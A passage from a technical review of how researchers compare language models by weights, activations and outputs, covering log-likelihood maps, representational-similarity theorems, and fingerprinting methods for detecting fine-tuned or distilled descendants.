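All of these scores depend on the texts. Random variation in the sample is a minor problem. When Kishino and colleagues drew a new set of 10,000 passages from the Pile, the divergences between training checkpoints of Pythia-410M correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. They did not test texts of a different kind, which could matter much more. The Pile is mostly English, so two models that differed only in their knowledge of Japanese would probably look almost identical on the map. With TokenPrint, the similarity between two Qwen models is 6.2 times that between a Qwen and a Llama model on prompts about Chinese knowledge, but the gap is smaller on code.

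A researcher can use this dependence deliberately, for example by adding code to the collection to spread out the programming models and reveal finer differences between them. Adding code also changes every other distance, so values in bits per byte are comparable between studies only if the studies use the same texts, preferably cut to the same length.

Tokenizers cause a different problem for each method. Log-likelihoods of whole texts are comparable across tokenizers, although the usual calculation counts only the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, and a model could generate the same text from other sequences.

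Methods that compare next tokens are harder to apply to models with different tokenizers. If one model completes "The president of the US is Joe" with the single token "Biden" and another with "Bi" and then "den", a comparison of first tokens would count the same answer as a disagreement. PhyloLM avoids this by having each model generate at least four tokens and comparing the first four characters, which are "Bide" in both cases. TokenPrint corrects for shared vocabulary, but this removes only overlap unrelated to the prompt, so it may still underestimate the similarity of models with different tokenizers. Raw scores are not directly comparable even among models with the same tokenizer, because the overlap between mismatched prompts is about 0.03 for pairs of Llama models and 0.13 for pairs of Pythia models.

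## What closeness on one measure implies about the others

A model computes its activations from its weights and its outputs from its activations. Models with similar weights therefore usually have similar activations and outputs, though the reverse often isn't true. But similar activations, at least as researchers usually measure them, are a poor guide to whether two models' outputs are similar.

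### From weights to outputs

Two models with the same architecture, tokenizer and weights perform the same calculation, so their activations and outputs are identical apart from rounding. If the weights differ slightly, the outputs normally differ only slightly too, because every step of the calculation is continuous. How much they differ depends on the direction of the change. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

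$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$$

where $G$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of weights.

The two-unit network that returns its own input, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has both sensitive and insensitive directions. Multiplying its input weights by 1.1 and dividing its output weights by 1.1 moves the weight vector by 0.19 and leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying all four weights by 1.1 moves the vector by 0.20 but multiplies every output by 1.21.

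Continuity guarantees small changes in output only for small enough changes in weights. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* includes an experiment over a longer distance. It mixes the weights of Llama-2-7b, its chat version and Vicuna 1.5 in various proportions:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + s\,(W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}}) + t\,(W_{\text{Vicuna}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Each choice of $s$ and $t$ gives a new model. The experiment used 36 of these models, which form a flat grid in weight space. The researchers computed a log-likelihood vector for each model and plotted the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. The grid was still recognisable, and neighbours in weight space were also neighbours in output space. This suggests that outputs change gradually all the way from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

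All three of these models share an ancestor. If two good models don't, a path between their weights can pass through a very bad model. The two-unit network has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and the copy with swapped units has weights (−1, 1, −1, 1). Both networks return their input, but the average of their weights is (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives a network that returns 0 for every input.

### From outputs to weights

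The swapped copy also shows that close outputs don't imply close weights, since it has the same outputs as the original but opposite weights. In practice, even models from a single training run can be close on one of these measures and not the other.

Kishino and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia late in training, from step 120,000 to step 130,000. They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point $t_0$, both in weights and in log-likelihood vectors, and fitted a power law to each:

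$$\|W_t-W_{t_0}\|^2\propto|t-t_0|^{c_w},\qquad \|q_t-q_{t_0}\|^2\propto|t-t_0|^{c_q}$$

An exponent of 1 is typical of a random walk, where the squared distance doubles when the number of steps doubles. The squared distance between log-likelihood vectors is proportional to the estimated KL divergence, so $c_q$ describes how fast the output distribution moves away from where it was. The last two columns give the growth these exponents imply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

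| Pythia model | $c_w$ (weights) | $c_q$ (outputs) | Growth in weights | Growth in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3 times | 2.1 times |

The weights keep changing while the outputs stay in a narrow region. Late in training, the outputs typically shift by 0.011 bits per byte in 1,000 steps. If this shift grows with the number of steps to the power 0.2, it would reach only about 0.017 bits per byte after 10,000 steps, far less than the 0.12 between two seeds. Early in training the two exponents were closer together, at 1.2 and 0.8. Repeating the analysis with exponentiated log-likelihoods changed the exponents by at most 0.01, so the logarithm does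 not explain the contrast between weights and outputs.

Kishino and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that hidden units can be reordered in many ways without changing the outputs, so many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. A long path through weight space can therefore stay within a small region of output space.

Reordering alone probably doesn't explain this drift. A reordered copy of a model is usually far from the original in weight space, and a run that drifts for 10,000 steps is unlikely to come near one. Rotations do give nearby copies with identical outputs, but the training objective does not push the weights in those directions. A simpler explanation, also given in the paper, is that training tends to settle in flat regions, where many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The test texts resemble the training data, so each entry of the log-likelihood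 vector is roughly one term of the training loss. The vector therefore hardly changes if the loss on each text hardly changes.

The ratio of the exponents is about 0.2, so along these runs the distance in outputs grows roughly as the fifth root of the distance in weights. This cannot hold for very small steps, where the change in a smooth network's outputs is proportional to the change in its weights. Kishino and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a description of the path that training took, not of the mapping in every direction. They call their analysis of the causes preliminary. It covers one family of models, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The ratio also rises from 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.36 in the largest, so the contrast may be weaker in still larger models.

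### When equal outputs force similar activations

Suppose two models have exactly the same output distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result about this case. They consider any model that computes its probabilities as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

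where $f(x)$ is the last activation for text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the row of the final weight matrix that belongs to token $y$. Language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens. The layers that produce $f(x)$ can be of any kind.

Comparing two tokens removes the denominator:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

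If $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one can write this equation for $M$ different tokens and collect the vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ as the columns of a matrix $L$. A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f(x)=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}f'(x)=A\,f'(x)$$

A single matrix $A$ converts the last activations of one model into those of the other, for every text. The two models must have the same vocabulary and last activations of the same length. The argument also requires that the activations and the token vectors each span the whole space. This condition is easy to satisfy when the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activations have dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has roughly 50,000 tokens.

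The natural score here is the mean canonical correlation, which is computed by matching directions in two sets of activations and equals 1 when each set is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Neighbour overlap is stricter, and even models with identical outputs can have different neighbour lists. Suppose three texts have the last activations (1, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1). By cosine, the middle one is closer to the first (0.78) than to the third (0.62). Doubling the second entry of every activation and halving the second entry of every token vector leaves all token scores, and so all probabilities, the same. But the middle activation becomes (1, 1.6), which is closer to the third (0.85) than to the first (0.53).

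### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether the result still holds when the outputs differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it does not when the difference is measured in KL divergence. For any positive bound, there are two models whose outputs have a KL divergence below that bound but whose last activations are far from any linear transformation of each other.

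A small version of their construction needs only four tokens and activations with two entries. In model A, the vectors for "are", "is", "were" and "was" point east, north, west and south. In model B, the vectors for "is" and "were" swap directions. All these vectors have length $\rho$ in both models. When a text continues with "are", its activation has length 1 and points the same way as the vector for "are", and likewise for the other words.

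Both models then predict the right word with the same confidence. For a text that continues with "are", the score of "are" is $\rho$, two other words get 0 and the word on the opposite side gets $-\rho$. The models disagree only about which wrong word is least likely. At $\rho=3$ this disagreement produces a KL divergence of 0.13 nats. At $\rho=12$ the right word gets nearly all the probability and the divergence falls to 0.00007 nats, although the activations have not changed.

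No linear transformation can turn the activations of A into those of B, because a linear transformation keeps opposite vectors opposite. The activations for "are" and "were" point in opposite directions in A but are at right angles in B.

The simulation by Nielsen and colleagues shows the same pattern. As they raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between their two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. This happens because KL divergence multiplies each disagreement by the token's probability. Two models can disagree completely about very unlikely tokens while barely increasing the KL divergence, and those disagreements can still correspond to large differences in the activations.

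The theorem is about linear similarity of the last activation, so it does not determine neighbour overlap. In the compass example, texts that continue with "are" form one group in both models. If there are many such texts, each one's nearest neighbours may well stay within the group, and only longer lists of neighbours would show that the groups have moved.

### Distances that do suffice

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that, when small, guarantees similar activations. For each token, it compares how the log-probability varies from text to text in the two models, after rescaling, and takes the token with the largest disagreement. It then repeats this with the roles of texts and tokens swapped. Because the log-probabilities are unweighted, a disagreement about a one-in-a-billion token counts as much as one about a likely token. In the simulation, this distance stayed near 1.32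 while the KL divergence approached zero.

If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of entries in each activation. With 4,096 entries, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0001. The image classifiers that the researchers trained were not close enough for the bound to apply, even though their activations had only two entries.

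Those classifiers sorted photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. In one run, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another between those for automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. The result resembles the compass example, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, which is large for ten classes. The experiment shows that two equally good models can have different activations, but it doesn't show that two models with close outputs can. In another experiment, on points in a plane, wider networks had closer outputs by the new distance and also more similar activations. Perhaps training larger networks makes pairs like the one in the theorem less likely.

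In 2026 the group followed up with a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared difference between two models' scores before the softmax, which are also known as logits:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\big(z_y(x)-z'_y(x)\big)^2$$

Each model's scores are first shifted to average zero. If $d_{\text{logit}}$ is small enough compared with how much the scores vary between texts, the mean canonical correlation has to be close to 1. A small KL divergence can guarantee a small $d_{\text{logit}}$ too, but only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum $\tau$:

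$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The bound then guarantees that $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is below 1 only if the divergence is under 0.00000005 nats.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distilling a teacher model into students trained to match either its probabilities (by KL divergence) or its scores. On an artificial dataset with seven classes, both kinds of student classified 99.9% of examples correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.999 for students trained on scores and 0.58 for those trained on KL divergence. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the correlations were about 0.77 and 0.52. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could predict features such as crest colour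 from the activations of the score-trained students, but did hardly better than chance with those of the KL-trained students.

On the artificial data and the birds, the score-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so these results do not isolate the effect of closeness in scores. None of the experiments in either paper uses a language model. The theorem covers language models, but it proves only that similar outputs with dissimilar activations are possible, not that ordinary training produces them.

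### From activations to outputs

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. This exception applies, for example, when two models have identical activations for every text but the rows for "are" and "is" are swapped in one model's final matrix. CKA and neighbour overlap are both exactly 1, since neither uses the final matrix, but one model predicts "is" wherever the other predicts "are".

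Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this freedom in networks with two linear layers, $h=W_1x$ and $y=W_2h$. They find that networks can be similar in their activations or their outputs without being similar in both. Changing only $W_2$ changes the outputs but not the activations $h$. Replacing $W_1$ with $BW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2B^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $B$, changes the activations but not the outputs.

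Braun and colleagues also find that networks whose outputs are robust to noise in the weights have much less of this freedom. For instance, making the activations 100 times smaller and $W_2$ 100 times larger multiplies the effect of any error in $W_1$ by 100. If training favours robust networks, trained models may agree more than the algebra requires.

Usama and Chang (*Convergence Without Understanding*, 2026) look for the same dissociation in real language models. They tested 14 chat models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and later added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, compared them using linear CKA, and checked the results with neighbour overlap ($k=5$).

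Similar activations did not make two models more likely to give the same answer; if anything, the opposite was true. The most direct evidence comes from splitting the problems by whether the two models' answers matched. In the middle layers, the average CKA was 0.906 for problems with the same answer and 0.951 for problems with different answers, and it was higher for different answers in 83 of the 91 pairs of models.

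Difficulty seems to explain much of this. On problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, the average CKA was 0.897, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. But each group mixes problems from all four subjects, and CKA depends heavily on large gaps between groups of inputs, so the mixture could affect the score. Within single subjects, the pattern is clear in science and misconceptions, negligible in common sense (a difference of 0.007) and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs a separate test.

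They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier, given the activations, could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. This would fit the other results, but the 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.917 that the paper gives elsewhere for deep layers, most of which should come after the dividing point. The gap of 0.6 therefore needs replication before it counts as strong evidence.

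Similar activations may also contain information that the models barely use. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict which of its answers were correct could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems.

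### Untrained models look more alike

Usama and Chang repeated their comparison on versions of the models with random weights. The untrained models were more similar than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. CKA's bias towards wide models cannot fully explain this, because neighbour overlap does not have that bias.

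Untrained models can score high because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input, so two problems with similar wording tend to get similar activations in any such network. The similarity between models then comes from the texts and the shared architecture, and training moves each model away from it in a different way. Untrained models cannot answer the problems at all, so a high score does not require shared knowledge or ability.

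A raw similarity of 0.6 or 0.8 between trained models therefore means little unless we know what untrained models score on the same texts. The same baseline would be useful for minimal pairs, because changing the words within a pair would also affect an untrained model.

### Which implications hold

None of these studies measures activation differences on minimal pairs. The theorems of Nielsen and colleagues concern linear similarity of the last activation, and Usama and Chang apply CKA and neighbour overlap to raw activations from many layers. The simplest counterexamples still apply to activation differences. Swapping two rows of the final matrix changes no activation, so it changes no activation difference. A reordered copy has perfect neighbour overlap with the original, so even the highest score implies nothing about the weights.

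| From | To | If the two models match exactly | If they are only close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Activations | Holds | Usually holds for small changes |
| Weights | Outputs | Holds | Usually holds for small changes |
| Outputs | Weights | Fails | Fails |
| Outputs | Activations | Holds for the last activation, up to a linear transformation | Fails for KL divergence; holds for sufficiently small logit distance |
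| Activations | Outputs | Fails unless the final matrices also match | Fails |
| Activations | Weights | Fails | Fails |

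## Telling fine-tuned, distilled and independently trained models apart

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it should resemble the parent in weights, activations and outputs. A student trained from fresh random weights on a teacher's outputs should resemble the teacher in outputs but not in weights. Measurements support both predictions about weights, but the predictions about outputs are less reliable. Some fine-tuned models produce outputs nearly as far from their parent's as from those of unrelated models, and some students' outputs are hardly closer to their teacher's than those of independent models are.

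### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a test of shared ancestry from the product of the two weight matrices in each feed-forward step:

$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Reordering the hidden units does not change $M$, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

In trained models, the diagonal entries of $M$ have an unusually large sum, which is negative in most layers. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this happens because each layer adds its result to its input and so learns only a correction. When they trained a small network without the addition, the pattern did not appear. Independently trained models share the pattern, so it carries no information about ancestry, and the method subtracts it:

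$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of rows and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose two unrelated models have the products

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\1&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

Written out as vectors, they have a cosine of 0.61, mostly because both have negative diagonals. The average diagonal entry is −2 in $M_A$ and −3 in $M_B$. Subtracting these averages leaves

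$$R_A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the cosine falls to −0.19. In real models the matrices are much larger, and the cosine for unrelated models is very close to 0.

The lineage score of two models is the average cosine between the $R$ matrices of their layers, matched one to one. It is 1 for identical models. To judge a pair, one compares its score with those of pairs of models known to be independent.

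Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 52 pairs of small networks with 16 layers each. They trained two original networks on artificial prediction tasks and made 15 descendants of each by fine-tuning, adding noise, pruning (setting some weights to zero) or quantizing, which gave 30 related pairs. Of the 22 unrelated pairs, 16 consisted of an original and a network trained on the same task from a different seed, and 6 consisted of an original and a distilled student that started from fresh weights.

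A second benchmark has 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Of these pairs, 21 are related and 24 are unrelated, including three with distilled students. The table gives each method's AUC for separating related from unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | Small networks | GPT-2-style models |
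|---|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signature | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance after matching layers | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Singular values | Weights | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| SVCCA (canonical correlations) | Activations | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CKA | Activations | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| IPGuard (decisions on borderline inputs) | Outputs | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The unrelated GPT-2-style models share an architecture and a corpus with the originals, so a perfect score means that this overlap caused no false matches. Distillation didn't cause any either. Comparing singular values works less well here, perhaps because models trained with the same recipe and data develop similar spectra, while pruning changes the spectrum of a true descendant. The GPT-2-style test used only three original models, though, so the perfect scores are based on few independent cases.

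Plain cosine similarity works as well as the new signature unless someone disguises the copy. Shuffling the hidden units of the small networks lowered the AUC to 0.86 for cosine similarity and to 0.50 (chance level) for the distance, while the signature's AUC stayed at 1.00.

A more thorough disguise would defeat the signature too. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that it would fail if the vectors that pass between layers were rotated, but they argue that the learned scale factors in models like Llama prevent a rotation from preserving the outputs. This protection is weak, because the scale factors can first be folded into the next matrix. Reordering the entries of those vectors throughout the model is even simpler. It preserves the outputs but turns $M$ into $PMP^\top$, which scrambles $R$ and would normally bring the score close to zero. A low score therefore does not rule out a disguised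 copy, although a high score is good evidence of shared ancestry.

On public models, the signature gave scores of 0.995 for Llama-2-7b and its chat version and 0.996 for Llama-2-7b and Vicuna. Code Llama, which Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.336, but none of the seven independent models with a similar design scored higher than 0.0004.

### Activations after heavy fine-tuning

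Activations can stay similar even when fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to test whether a suspect model descends from a known one. It runs both models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and compares their activations at layer 18. With Llama-2-7b as the known model, its descendants scored 0.997 on average, with Code Llama at 0.995, while unrelated models averaged 0.22.

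The same study computed a plain cosine between all the weights of two models. It was 0.9985 for Vicuna and about 0.01 for Code Llama, but fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. WizardMath had far less extra training than Code Llama, yet its cosine was only 0.025, even though a measure unaffected by reordering gave 0.999 for its last two layers. One possible cause is added vocabulary, because a few extra rows in the token lookup table would shift every later entry when the matrices are joined into one long vector.

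REEF can distinguish some models that share only an architecture. OpenLLaMA and Amber have the same design as Llama-2-7b but different training data, and both scored low. The study did not include models trained on the same data from different seeds, so it does not rule out shared data as an explanation for a high score. The GPT-2-style benchmark includes that comparison on a small scale, where CKA reached an AUC of only 0.86.

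*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) repeated REEF on 34 models, 22 of which had a known source among the others. The true source ranked first for 15 of these models and in the top three for 21. Identifying the source is harder than separating descendants from unrelated models, because several candidates may belong to the same family.

### Students without their teacher's weights

As expected, the distilled students' weights in the GPT-2-style benchmark did not match those of their teachers. The students' average lineage score was 0.002, compared with 0.003 for independently trained models and 0.980 for fine-tuned ones.

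The distilled students and their teacher agreed on the most probable next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did. All of these models were trained on TinyStories, and the students' training gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the actual stories, so most of the agreement would probably have existed without the teacher. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the prediction about outputs, though it confirms the one about weights.

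For activations, the closest case in the REEF study is FuseLLM. Its developers started from Llama-2-7b and trained it to match the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA and MPT. FuseLLM's CKA with Llama-2-7b is 0.9996. Its scores with the other two models, whose weights it does not share, are 0.67 and 0.62. Zhang and colleagues count these as successful identifications.

However, distillation can explain almost none of this similarity. CKA is a cosine, so the scores correspond to angles of 1.6 degrees between FuseLLM and Llama-2-7b and 47.8 degrees between FuseLLM and OpenLLaMA. The triangle inequality then limits the angle between Llama-2-7b and OpenLLaMA to 49.4 degrees, so their CKA is at least 0.65. If all three scores come from the same layer and texts, training on OpenLLaMA's outputs raised the similarity by at most about 0.02. The limit for MPT is about the same.

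This also means that two models that share no weights can score 0.65, much more than the average of 0.22 for unrelated models. That score is hard to reconcile with the low score the same study reports for OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7b, unless the two comparisons used different versions of OpenLLaMA.

Wu and colleagues looked for traces of a teacher in the outputs of larger models. They sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model as R1, and checked how often smaller models gave the same first token. R1's Llama-based student agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of the prompts, compared with 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Distillation might explain this ten-point gain, but so might training on any other set of good answers. Two Qwen3 models agreed on 86% and an InternLM model on 85%, though none of these is a documented student of R1. The students as a group did not differ significantly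 from the other models ($p=0.13$).

### The parents of five R1 students

Each of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models started with the weights of a parent model and was then trained with a different model, R1, as its teacher. Wu and colleagues tried to identify each student's parent from outputs alone by ranking 33 candidates by their top-token overlap with the student. The true parent is in bold.

| R1 student | Closest candidate | Second closest |
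|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** (0.26) |
| Qwen 7B | **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (0.31) | R1 student, Qwen 14B (0.24) |
| Qwen 14B | R1 student, Qwen 32B (0.47) | **Qwen2.5-14B** (0.46) |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | **Qwen2.5-32B** (0.57) |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | **Llama-3.1-8B** (0.29) |

The true parent was in the top two every time but came first only once. That one success is impressive because the student's tokenizer and size would have suggested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead of the mathematics model. The scores vary a lot. Three of the five students overlap with their parent by only 0.26 to 0.31, not much above the average of 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. A fine-tuned model's outputs are therefore not always close to its parent's.

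A simple geometric model can explain why outputs lead to the right family but often to the wrong member. Suppose post-training shifts a base model's outputs by a vector $u$ to produce one descendant and by $v$ to produce another. The first descendant is at distance $\|u\|$ from the base and $\|u-v\|$ from its sibling. The sibling is closer when

$$2\,u\cdot v > \|v\|^2$$

For two shifts of the same length, this means a cosine above 0.5. Such a high cosine is plausible for outputs, because an Instruct model and an R1 student have both learned to answer questions, and two R1 students have learned from the same teacher's text. In weight space, separate fine-tuning runs adjust billions of numbers, and their updates are probably closer to perpendicular, which would put the base nearer than the sibling. This explanation is only a sketch, because top-token overlap is not a Euclidean distance. It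 also doesn't explain why Qwen3-0.6B came first for the smallest student, though the margin there was only 0.01.

When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from the list of candidates, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. A plausible top candidate therefore doesn't prove that the true parent is on the list.

The results barely changed after the correction for shared vocabulary, so a common tokenizer is not the main explanation. Shared data is harder to rule out, because separately trained models can have very similar outputs if they learned from the same corpus. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by an output-matching score from earlier work, Pythia-1.4b was more similar to an independent model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile (0.798) than to one of its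 own fine-tuned versions (0.771).

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for the order of the training data instead of its content. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. A model and its descendants should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that the original model was trained on last.

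The test needs a record of the order in which model $A$ saw its training examples. For a sample of examples $x_i$, seen at times $t_i$, one asks the suspect model $B$ for their probabilities and computes the rank correlation

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{p_B(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

The reference model, which must be independent of $A$, corrects for differences in how predictable the texts are. In one trial on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and $8\times10^{-20}$ with a similar Pythia model as the reference.

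Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an independent model should show no systematic preference for examples that came late in $A$'s training, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts. This makes the p-values exact. If the models are independent, the correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.001 for a million examples. For related models, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, which is small but detectable with a large sample.

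In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from 1.4-billion-parameter models that had become much worse at predicting their original training data. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the trace left by the data order of the first 70,000 training steps was still detectable 70,000 steps later, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$.

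A model trained on the same corpus with a different seed and data order showed no signal, with p-values between 0.54 and 0.85. This rules out shared data as an explanation for a positive result, but a shared data order can still produce one. The Pythia models of different sizes have no weights in common, yet they all test positive because they saw the Pile in the same order. The test also showed that the model published as Pythia-2.8b-deduped was mislabelled, since it matches the order of the original Pile ($p\approx10^{-60}$), not that of the deduplicated version. Outside such suites, two developers are very unlikely to use the same random order by chance.

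Distillation could also produce a positive result, because the student learns from outputs that carry a trace of the teacher's training order. A student with fresh weights therefore does not count as independent of its teacher here, although it does in the weight-based tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test distilled students, but they needed at least several hundred thousand tokens to find the trace consistently in text written by a Pythia model. A student may train on billions of tokens from its teacher, so it could plausibly inherit the trace. Until somebody tests this, a positive result cannot show whether a model was fine-tuned or distilled.

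The test can work through a service that returns only text, because one can estimate the probabilities by sampling. With three million training excerpts and one sampled token per excerpt, the p-value for OLMo-7B was $1.6\times10^{-4}$.

### Traces of the starting weights

Most fingerprinting methods are tested on fine-tuned models, where detection is comparatively easy, as Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeedPrints*. Their own method looks for preferences that a model has even before training because of its random starting weights.

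*Transformers Are Born Biased*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, measures these preferences in untrained models. In one experiment, a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters received 10,000 sequences of random tokens. With one seed, the model predicted the same next token for 6.35% of the sequences, and with another seed it predicted a single different token for 10.2%. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, each would come up 0.002% of the time. The lookup tables were identical for both seeds, so the difference came from the layers in between.

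The feed-forward layers cause part of this bias. Their activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the activations for all texts in a common direction that depends on the seed. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over many tokens. The model then gives higher probability to tokens whose output vectors point in that direction.

The bias is much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where the most frequently predicted token accounted for 0.06 to 0.09% of predictions and changed with sequence length. The strong results for GPT-2-style models may therefore not apply to every design.

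SeedPrints can distinguish models that differ only in their random seed, so shared data, architecture or training recipe alone cannot produce a match. A distilled student initialized with its own random weights should not match its teacher. But two models that started from the same random weights and trained on different corpora should match, even though neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

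Individual training runs also leave traces in ordinary generated text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell which model had written a text, even when the models differed only in their random seeds.

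## Do activation differences track shared pre-training data?

According to Zhou and colleagues, "linguistic similarity is significantly influenced by training data exposure". Linguistic similarity is their name for the cosine between two activation differences, and exposure means roughly how much text in a language the model was trained on. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues mention BLiMP, the English collection, and summarise the finding more broadly, writing that "model similarity is significantly influenced by the pre-training dataset".

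Two models can be trained on the same amount of Chinese text without sharing a single document, so these statements are not equivalent. To get from the measurements to the broader statement, one has to show that models cluster by training language, that the training text causes the clusters, and that sharing a language means sharing a corpus. Anyone using activation differences to detect shared data would also want to know whether they detect it better than other measures do.

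### Two clusters on Chinese pairs, one on English

To draw a map of their 104 models, Zhou and colleagues turned each neighbour overlap $O$ into a distance, $-\log O$. An overlap of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.22, and an overlap of 0.2 gives 1.61. UMAP, a method similar in purpose to t-SNE, then placed models with small distances between them close together.

The models form two clusters on the Chinese pairs. One consists mostly of multilingual models and bilingual models for English and Chinese, the other mostly of models trained only on English. On the English pairs, the models form a single cluster. The split is probably real, even though maps of this kind can exaggerate gaps, because the Chinese overlap scores themselves have two peaks, while the English and Russian scores have one. The split appears in the Chinese collection, not in BLiMP.

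The single peak on the Russian pairs weakens the claim. The set includes some models trained on a lot of Russian text, such as Cohere's Aya-23, and others trained on almost none. If training language were enough to produce clusters, we would expect two clusters here as well. Perhaps the Russian scores are too low to show a split.

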